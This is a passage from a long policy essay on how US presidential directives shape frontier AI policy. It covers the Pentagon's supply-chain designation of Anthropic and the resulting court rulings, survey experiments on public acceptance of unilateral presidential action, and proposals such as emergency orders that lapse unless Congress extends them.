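Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner argued in *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* (2020) that this kind of arithmetic makes presidents look freer than they are. They conceded that Congress rarely overturns a directive, but argued that presidents also hold back many directives because they expect opposition. Hearings, critical speeches and bills that are sure to fail can turn voters against a policy, and an unpopular president has more trouble achieving other goals. Kriner and Eric Schickler found in *Investigating the President* (2016) that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall as committees spent more days investigating them.

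The June letter fits their argument in some respects. Members of both parties questioned it within a week, and Commerce exempted the first recipients on June 26, the deadline the four representatives had given for a reply. But Anthropic was negotiating with officials throughout, and one of its customers had sued, so nobody can say how much the representatives' letter contributed to the exemptions.

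Trump's second term is a harder case for Christenson and Kriner. He signed more executive orders in 2025 than Biden did in four years, although polls showed more disapproval than approval for most of that year. They could answer that he might have gone further if he had been popular. Public opinion also checks a president only when people know what he did, and voters cannot object to a test result they never see or a threat that persuades a company to back down in private.

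### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, they will gain the power to compel testimony and documents. Robert Garcia, the California Democrat who is expected to lead the House Oversight Committee, advised the administration to "LAWYER UP" (NPR, *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, has promised to investigate Lutnick and the Commerce Department over Nvidia (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). A committee could use the same inquiry to demand the technical evaluations behind the June letter. But AI directives will compete for attention with the Epstein files, immigration enforcement and the president's business interests.

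A subpoena does not guarantee an answer. The president can claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department, which answers to him, decides whether to prosecute an official who refuses to appear. A committee can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

The new Senate majority can also refuse to confirm nominees, which doesn't require agreement from the House or the president. This could matter for frontier AI because the Senate confirms the NSA's director, who sets the threshold for covered models, and the undersecretary who runs BIS. Senators could hold up the next nominee for either job until they received the test results they had asked for, though the president can often fill a vacancy with an acting official for months.

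Passing laws will be much harder. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Stevenson calculates that to override a veto they need 11 Republican senators and, on NBC's estimate of 259 Democratic seats, 31 House Republicans. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. It also describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

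Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more. A dozen would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, if they all voted the same way again. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute thought such coalitions were no longer inconceivable, particularly for bills that return power from the president to Congress.

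Congress has overridden a Trump veto once, on the annual defense bill on January 1, 2021, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a federal AI research program, but Trump vetoed the bill for other reasons. Most Republicans who voted to override were protecting a bill that Congress passes every year, and Trump had 19 days left in office, compared with the two years he will have left in January 2027.

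## Decisions that depend on the president and on particular companies

In May 2026, a former adviser apparently stopped a presidential directive with a phone call, whereas opponents may need a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress to overturn one. This is an example of personalization, in which policy depends on the president's own views, contacts and disputes rather than on a general rule or settled process.

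Voters choose a president partly for his views, so those views are supposed to shape policy. They reduce democratic legitimacy when nobody could have predicted a decision from any published rule, and when a different person calling the president, or another company in the same position, would have got a different result. Frontier AI policy has been personalized in three ways: it has followed the president's latest conversation, given favored executives access, and placed burdens on one named company.

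### The signing that Trump called off

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington, the White House called it off (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

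One unnamed official said David Sacks had called Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", and derailed the order. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry from the AI industry that voluntary review of new models could become licensing in practice, slow American companies and help China. Another unnamed source's explanation was that Trump "just hates regulation".

The leaked draft would have placed few demands on the industry. Like the final order, it dealt mostly with the government's own cyber defenses and made testing voluntary. The drafters had already included the sentence ruling out any mandatory license, so they had tried to answer the objection that Sacks reportedly raised.

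Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony and under the same title. The main known change was to the testing period, which the R Street Institute says fell from 90 days to 30 after industry leaders complained about delay. The government's early access shrank, but perhaps by less than 60 days, because the two periods may end at different points. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the 90 days as a window before public release, while the 30 days in the final order end when a model is released to other trusted partners, who may get it some time before the public does.

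The shorter period may be better policy. A developer that waited 90 days would ship later than a rival that refused to take part. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, so the government's testers might not have kept up. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits were worth the delay, though Frazier had himself proposed a similar testing period.

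The way Trump reached the decision is harder to defend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed, and if nobody knew about the call, the order's supporters had no chance to answer Sacks before Trump changed his mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein go a little beyond the evidence when they conclude that AI policy depends on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged mandatory testing, and Trump did not take their advice either, so his dislike of regulation looks fairly steady. The call seems to have affected the timing of the order and perhaps the length of the testing period. Even so, a company planning a summer release could not have known in late May whether officials would ask for 90 days, 30 or none.

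### The "Super Intelligence" order

Trump's order of September 29, 2026, on what to call AI is a milder case. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in official documents and communications. A president may tell his own staff which words to use, and the order requires nothing of companies.

The new name could still cause confusion. Researchers and legislators already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and Bernie Sanders wants to ban it. If federal officials use almost the same word for chatbots and fraud detection, readers of a government report will have to work out which kind of system it describes. Statutes still refer to "artificial intelligence", and an executive order cannot amend them.

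### Access to the White House

Sacks could change the order because he could reach the president. Most people with an opinion about frontier AI cannot reach him, and the guests at the signing and at the September lunch came largely from the companies the policies concerned. Officials have good reasons to talk to these companies' executives, who know what their unreleased models can do.

Companies that are not political friends of the White House can also get access. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump promised never to do business with Anthropic again, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet its CEO, Dario Amodei. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she wanted to discuss the company's new Mythos model. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, but it got a meeting because it had something the White House needed. That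 is a better reason for access than friendship, but it does not help a university researcher or a consumer group.

Private access also makes motives hard to judge. Amazon, whose reported warning about Fable 5 preceded the June 12 letter, is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so it could both gain and lose from limits on Anthropic. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Federal lobbying law requires firms to disclose which agencies they lobby and on what subjects, but not who contacted whom or what they said. Many agencies do record private contacts while writing a rule, which lets rivals see the arguments and reply.

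The June order could make access more valuable, because officials may help a developer choose which "trusted partners" see a model early. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this lets the government favor some companies over others. A bank with early access to a model like Mythos could repair its software before criminals had the same tool, while other banks would have to wait.

### How a contract dispute became a security designation

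The Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out these facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

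In the fall of 2025, defense officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons without human control and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Officials replied that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law.

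Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defense.

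Agencies that were not involved in the dispute complied within days. The housing finance regulator stopped using Claude, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize it, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS". More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

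The government gave its written reasons after the announcement, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the next working day. Its author was Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said the question had led to a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

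### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Congress assigned challenges under them to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In both, it claimed that he had exceeded his authority under the statute, punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail the case the company lost.

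| | Defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
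| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated against public criticism | Officials acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic was entitled to it beforehand | Notice and a chance to reply afterwards were enough |

The two courts reached opposite results partly because the statutes differ. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. He thought the 2018 act was broader, and that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, it could build in limits that the military does not want. Judge Karen Henderson had said in May that she saw no evidence of malice (Axios, *Government doubles down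 on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). She dissented, arguing that the act covers deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms.

The courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from largely the same events. Lin stressed that the two restrictions had been in force for two years with no recorded security concern, and that officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. She also cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. The majority in Washington also has a good point, because Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract term and made it before Amodei publicly refused. Officials may well have been reacting to both the contract term and the public refusal.

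Anthropic won broadly but not completely in San Francisco. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial dealings with the company, and Lin ruled against most of the agencies that had followed Trump's post. But she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies what to stop buying, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

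For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

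### Whether officials treated similar companies alike

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, and OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. The government treated Anthropic differently because the company refused. That refusal would fully justify giving the contract to someone else, but Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the government could decline to buy Claude without applying a supply-risk label that harms the company's reputation (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

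It is less clear that the refusal made Claude more dangerous than its rivals. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version regardless of the contract, but OpenAI and xAI could do the same. A defender of the government's position can answer that a company's open resistance to some military uses is evidence of how it may behave later. But that evidence is largely what Anthropic said, so it is hard to act on it without also penalizing the company for speaking.

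The June export letter raises a similar question. The R Street Institute objected that the technique that alarmed the government also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. The government may have treated Anthropic's models differently because they were more capable, and Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had played any part. Commerce sends these letters privately, so outsiders cannot check either explanation. A rival with an equally capable model might have received a letter, a quiet warning or nothing.

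### Why general rules matter

Locke defended a ruler's discretion in emergencies, but he also wrote that governments should ordinarily rule by published laws that are the same for "the favourite at court" and the countryman at his plough. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained one reason in *The Morality of Law* (1964), with a story about a king named Rex who decides every dispute separately. After hundreds of decisions, his subjects still cannot find a pattern, so they do not know what he expects of them.

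Anthropic was in much the same position. Before 2026, no American company was known to have received a supply chain designation, and no court had interpreted either statute, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon's instructions on the older law described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A company with a Top Secret clearance could hardly have foreseen that a disagreement over contract terms would put it in that group. Hegseth warned Anthropic on February 24, three days before he acted, but other companies could not tell from that warning where the limits were.

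General rules also make it harder for officials to reward friends and punish critics, since a rule that hurts a critic hurts everyone in the same position. Without such rules, a penalty on a single company can discipline a whole industry. Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Trade groups for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. One of these groups, CCIA, had supported Anthropic in court and complained of growing uncertainty after the September ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

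Justice Jackson gave a more directly democratic reason in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). He warned that officials who can pick out a few people to bear a burden escape the political retribution they would face if they imposed it on many. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges in Washington who refused to suspend the designation in April described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That limited harm gave the court a reason to wait when weighing it against military needs during a conflict. It also means that a politician who targets one company risks little political retribution.

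A general rule can be simple. By July 2026 Congress was considering language in a defense bill that would forbid the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Under such a rule, Hegseth could still have bought from OpenAI, and every supplier would have known that it would lose only the deal it refused.

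### When one company is the problem

Some risks come from only one company. If only one developer has a model that can break into hospital computer systems, an order covering the whole industry would burden firms that have done nothing dangerous. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical military technology cannot keep control over its lawful uses, because commanders need to know that it will work. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize officials and turn down their business. The majority in Washington likewise thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

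Governments constantly make decisions about single companies, such as awarding a contract or granting a license. These decisions are compatible with general rules if officials apply a standard they would apply to anyone and give reasons that others can compare with the next case. When the government bars a federal contractor, it normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond. Congress left those steps out of the older supply chain law but required other safeguards, including that the Pentagon explain to congressional committees what milder measures it had considered. Lin found no such explanation in Hegseth's letters to the committees.

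Congress also singles out companies and responds to lobbying. In 2024 it passed a law that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. But a lobbyist who wants a favor in a statute needs majorities in two chambers, where rivals can lobby against it, and the result is public. Persuading a president can take a single conversation. The ban on bills of attainder also limits Congress, but judges have generally not applied it to the executive branch, so Anthropic had to rely on other protections.

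### Responsibility without reasons

The strongest defense of personal decisions is Kagan's point that voters can hold a president responsible for a policy they know is his. Trump's February post made clear that the ban on Anthropic was his, whereas a committee of agencies might have obscured who was responsible. The post also helped Anthropic in court, because Lin treated its language as evidence of retaliation. Trump's motive would have been harder to prove if an official had handled the matter in a dry letter, which gives future presidents a reason to be less open.

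Knowing who made a decision is useful even when the reasons are secret, because Congress knows whom to question and voters can judge any consequences they can see. But if officials restrict an AI model to prevent an attack and no attack follows, the president can take credit for firmness whether or not the restriction was needed. Without the reasons, voters can't tell whether he acted on a real danger, a mistake or a grudge.

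The Anthropic litigation is unusually good evidence of what is gained when officials give reasons for a decision. On March 17 Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude around a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access the model once the military had installed it. Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later, and the government's lawyers eventually said that such access was not the department's "true concern". They relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

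The government filed its whole record on the public docket, so it had not needed to keep these reasons secret. Disclosure let anyone see which claim had failed and which had survived, though it did not guarantee that Anthropic would win, since the judges in Washington accepted the argument about future versions. Commerce withdrew the June letter before a court could test its reasons in the same way, so voters know that Lutnick signed it but cannot tell whether he was right.

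## What polls and experiments show about public acceptance

Ordinary polls reveal little about whether people mind how a president makes policy, because respondents rarely separate the method from the policy or the president. Someone who dislikes Trump will usually dislike his executive orders too. Political scientists have therefore run survey experiments that randomly assign people to read slightly different accounts of the same policy. If one group rates the president lower, the difference in wording is probably the cause.

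### A penalty for acting alone

The best evidence that Americans do care whether a president works with Congress or acts alone comes from an experiment with hypothetical presidential candidates. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), the political scientists Reeves and Rogowski described three candidates to a nationally representative sample of about 1,700 adults, without mentioning a party. Jones wanted to let doctors in veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, Davis wanted new tax breaks for corporations, and Smith wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe to deter Russia. Some respondents read that the candidates would "work with Congress to pass a bill", others read that they would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency", and a control group read only what the candidates wanted.

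The table gives the change, in percentage points, when a candidate promised to act alone rather than through Congress.

| Policy | Support for the candidate | Approval of his handling of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | −12 | −19 |
| Corporate tax breaks | −9 | −12 |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | −3 (could be chance) | −6 |

Respondents were also at least 19 points less likely to think that a candidate who would act alone respected the rule of law, and they did not see him as a stronger leader. The penalty was generally largest among people who agreed with the policy. That matters because a president can ignore critics who would never vote for him, but not his own supporters.

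Reeves and Rogowski also used a February 2015 survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of whom approved of presidents using executive orders. People who strongly disapproved of orders in general were less likely to support nine well-known presidential actions. The gap was 42 points for Truman's seizure of the steel mills and 20 points even for Lincoln's freeing of slaves in the rebel states. This is weaker evidence because researchers can't randomly assign people an opinion of executive orders. Respondents also answered the question about orders in general just before those about the nine actions, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

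Acting by directive can lower a president's approval even when Congress is deadlocked and he cannot get a law instead. Reeves and Rogowski (2020) tested this case in *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict, and Public Evaluations of Direct Presidential Action*, using a sample of about 4,000 people in March 2018. Everyone read about an unnamed president who wanted a policy change that Congress would not pass. In one version he only criticized Congress, while in the other he also changed the policy himself. On immigration, 52% approved of how he handled the issue when he only criticized Congress, compared with 43% when he also acted. Acting lowered approval by 6 points on health care and 4 points on sanctions against a state sponsor of terrorism. People who wanted the new policy did not approve of him more when he achieved it, and on health care and sanctions they approved of him less.

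These results suggest that many Americans don't accept the gap-filling argument, at least for an unnamed president. But none of the three stories mentioned harm from delay, which the argument assumes. Reeves and Rogowski also cite their own earlier work suggesting that people accept unilateral action more readily when Congress will not act. Both results could hold if people find such action more forgivable during a deadlock but still prefer no action. In *No Blank Check* (2022), Reeves and Rogowski use further surveys and experiments from 2017 to 2020 to argue that the public's dislike of unilateral power restrains presidents.

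### Experiments with real presidents

The penalty mostly disappears when researchers name a president people know. *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) reports five experiments within nationally representative surveys. In one, half the respondents read that Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation, and the other half that he was doing it by unilateral action. Support for his efforts was 73% in the first group and 71% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance (Christenson and Kriner, 2016, *When it comes to executive actions*). Democrats, Republicans and people with student debt didn't care which method he used. An experiment on immigration gave a similar result.

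In another of their experiments, everyone read that Obama had used unilateral power aggressively, and half also read that he did so because of gridlock in Congress. Democrats strongly supported presidents acting this way and Republicans almost uniformly opposed it, whether or not they had read the explanation. Only independents became more supportive when they learned about the gridlock. The gap-filling argument may therefore persuade mainly people without strong party loyalties.

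Two large experiments from 2020 also found no general penalty. In *Executive Power in Crisis*, Lowande and Rogowski (2021) surveyed more than 8,000 adults on March 30, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They described eleven possible policies either as an order signed by Trump or as a law passed by Trump and Republicans in Congress. Support was nearly the same in both versions. The largest difference was 5 points in favor of the order, for a policy requiring companies to produce medical supplies at set prices. People in places with more Covid cases were no more tolerant of orders than people elsewhere.

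Goehring and Lowande, in *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking* (2024), surveyed 4,350 adults in September 2020. Each respondent read a story about Trump or Obama and one of 15 policy topics, such as endangered wildlife or trade barriers. In the story, the president either took a position, worked with Congress on a bill, or signed an executive order. They predicted in advance that respondents would rate the president lower for signing an order, but they found no such penalty. Respondents who read about an order were about 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump. This result is hard to interpret because it also appeared when the story was about Obama.

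About a week later, the researchers reached nearly half of the respondents again and told them whether the president had got the result he wanted. Respondents were about 6 points less likely to approve of his handling of the issue if he had failed. Success did not raise his approval further, apparently because people had already given him credit for the announcement. So presidents who want approval have a reason to announce policies they may not carry out, unless voters are likely to hear about the failure. Goehring and Lowande doubt that voters usually do, since the *New York Times* mentioned only about 15 unilateral actions a year between 2001 and 2018.

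### Why the results differ

People seem to notice when a president acts alone, but they give it little weight if they already have an opinion of him. Goehring and Lowande's respondents, like Reeves and Rogowski's, thought that a president who signed an order had less respect for the rule of law, but they did not rate him lower overall. Candidate Jones's promise to bypass Congress counts for a lot because respondents know almost nothing else about him, whereas they probably made up their minds about Trump or Obama years ago.

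Reeves and Rogowski offer a different explanation for Christenson and Kriner's results. Presidents avoid orders that would cause an outcry, so the public tends to tolerate the real orders that researchers can ask about. That may be true of student loans, but it does not explain the pandemic experiment, because nobody had yet carried out any of the eleven policies and some were extreme.

Objections from members of Congress can also make people care more about procedure, perhaps even those who would otherwise ignore it. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner 2017) reports five further experiments in which support for unilateral action fell when Congress objected to it, on constitutional grounds or on the merits.

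None of the policies described above concerned frontier AI, so applying the results to AI directives involves some guesswork. A direct test would describe the same safety duty as a statute to one group, an executive order to another and a voluntary accord to a third, and would vary whether the president was named. If voters don't yet have firm party positions on AI, the way a policy is made might matter more to them than it did for student loans. But they would know the directive was Trump's or Biden's, and many would judge it by that.

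### Who Americans want to regulate AI

Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI. A February and March survey of 1,330 people, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. 65% chose "too little", including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, and 8% chose "too much". In a May Fox News poll, reported in Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

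A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27 suggests that people want binding rules. A large majority favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the same poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but respondents did not have to choose between the two goals.

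People who support AI rules may not want the president to make them alone. In a Fox News poll published in December 2025 on who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. This result counts against presidential directives, but it does not refute the gap-filling argument, because people who prefer Congress might still want the president to act if Congress does nothing. Some voters who did not choose the president may also have been thinking of Trump rather than the office.

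The industry's narrow lead is surprising, because 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But the questions differ, since a voter can distrust executives and still think only engineers understand the technology. Companies also admitted several serious security failures in the nine months between the polls.

Answers about who should regulate AI also depend heavily on the choices pollsters offer. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government. But Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites a poll in which 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately. The word "politicians", if the pollster used it, may have led some people to favour the states.

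In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Only Congress could give such an agency general power over private companies, so these voters were in effect asking for a statute. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes similar support in July for a federal agency and a government-designed safety test.

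Many of the same people doubt that the government would do the job well. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 36% of voters in a January Fox News poll were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, little changed from 39% in 2023. Party attitudes have changed more, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. The president is now a Republican, so people may be judging him when pollsters ask about "the government".

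*Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in an online poll on September 15 and 16 whether they approved of "Donald Trump's handling of AI policy". Among all respondents, 19% approved, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure. So an argument about procedure might persuade some of his own voters. But the question was about his AI policy in general, and people who disapproved may have wanted stricter rules rather than a different process.

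Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before Trump signed the September accord, so the poll could not ask about it. Respondents' distrust of company leaders and support for required benchmarks suggest that many would find voluntary promises inadequate. Some might still welcome the outside auditors as a first step.

On policy in general, Americans say they prefer Congress to act. A poll of 3,251 adults during the first 100 days of Trump's second term found that most supported changing policy through traditional channels, according to APM Research Lab's *Americans wary about the president taking unconventional actions*. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026), an advocacy group's report critical of Trump's use of executive orders, cites similar polling and counts 292 orders between his inauguration and October 22, 2026. Christenson and Kriner's experiments suggest that people may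 not apply this preference consistently once they know who issued an order and what it does.

### What public acceptance can prove

Asking people whether they support a directive does not measure whether they think it is legitimate. In *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority* (2016), Braman gave students and online workers a made-up article about a president's power to act, and found that they judged whether the action was desirable differently from whether it was legitimate. Someone can want frontier models tested and still think the president has no right to require the tests.

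Public support gives some idea of whether a policy will last and whether people will cooperate with it. The experiments also matter for accountability, because if voters overlook how a policy was made when they know who the president is, they may punish him for a policy that fails but are unlikely to punish him for refusing to hear opponents or give reasons. Hamilton argued that the public can hold a single executive responsible, but that accountability would then protect people better against bad results than against bad procedure, and courts and Congress would have to protect the procedure.

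The public's acceptance of a directive cannot show that the president was entitled to issue it. In Lowande and Rogowski's pandemic experiment, about 36% of respondents supported delaying the November 2020 election and 32% supported dissolving Congress until its members were safe. Whether Trump would act by order or through a law made little difference to their support. During the Second World War, more Americans supported than opposed Franklin Roosevelt's order to intern Japanese Americans. By 2015, only 19% of respondents in Reeves and Rogowski's survey approved of it, although the way Roosevelt had issued it was the same.

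## Ways to act quickly with more public and congressional control

Voters rarely punish a president for how he made a policy, so the law has to protect the policymaking process. Congress could let officials act against a dangerous AI model within hours and still require them to get approval, answer questions, give reasons or undergo review soon afterwards. These requirements reduce different harms to democratic legitimacy, and one statute could combine them.

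### Orders that lapse unless Congress approves them

Today a president can usually keep a directive in force with the support of 34 senators. Congress could shift the burden to the president by passing a statute that makes emergency orders expire after a fixed period unless both chambers vote to extend them. This would comply with *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes, because each extension would be an ordinary law, which the president would normally be glad to sign.

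An expiry date improves accountability by reducing what a president gains from moving first. In the example on the 0-to-10 policy scale, the old policy was at 2, the median senator wanted 4, and the president's veto protected a directive at 6. If the directive expires, the Senate can make him choose between a bill at 4 and a return to 2, and he will sign the bill.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a rising vote threshold for extending emergencies in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to the September 11 attacks. The president could declare an emergency alone for a week or so while legislators considered it. A simple majority could then extend it for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. At 80%, 21 senators could end an emergency that the other 79 wanted to continue.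 Ackerman also wanted the opposition to hold a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency.

Bills to amend the National Emergencies Act take a simpler approach. In 2019 Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed ending declared emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them, with another vote every year. Committees in both chambers approved bills with a 30-day limit in 2024, but neither chamber passed one. The bills largely exempted emergencies under IEEPA, and Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not depend on a declared emergency. To cover frontier models, Congress would have to write a similar time limit into export-control law or a new AI statute.

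An expiry rule lets officials act immediately, but this is also its main weakness, because an order can take effect and end before Congress has to vote on it. The June letter lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have forced a vote. A shorter limit would force votes on more orders but give legislators less time to find out whether the danger was real, and frightened legislators may approve whatever the president asks for.

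Ackerman's rising threshold is also less suited to AI than to the terrorist attacks he had in mind, after which the panic fades and the police regain control. A model that can break into hospital computers can still do so six months later unless the hospitals have repaired their software, yet 21 senators could then force the government to allow its release. A rising threshold works better for a stopgap that gives Congress time to legislate than for a restriction that may need to last.

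### Immediate effect, then comments and answers

Agencies can already put some rules into effect before taking public comments, but they often never respond to the comments. Congress could fix this by making these rules expire unless the agency responds and issues a final version by a set date.

Workplace safety law lets the government act quickly and take public comment afterward. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the labor secretary can issue an emergency standard that takes effect on publication if workers face a grave danger. The standard also serves as a proposed rule, and the secretary is supposed to finish a permanent one within six months. In June 2021 the Labor Department issued an emergency standard to protect health care workers from Covid-19. Six months later it had not finished the permanent rule, and it withdrew most of the emergency standard while infections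 were rising. A deadline puts pressure on officials to finish a permanent rule, but if they miss it, the public can lose a protection it still needs.

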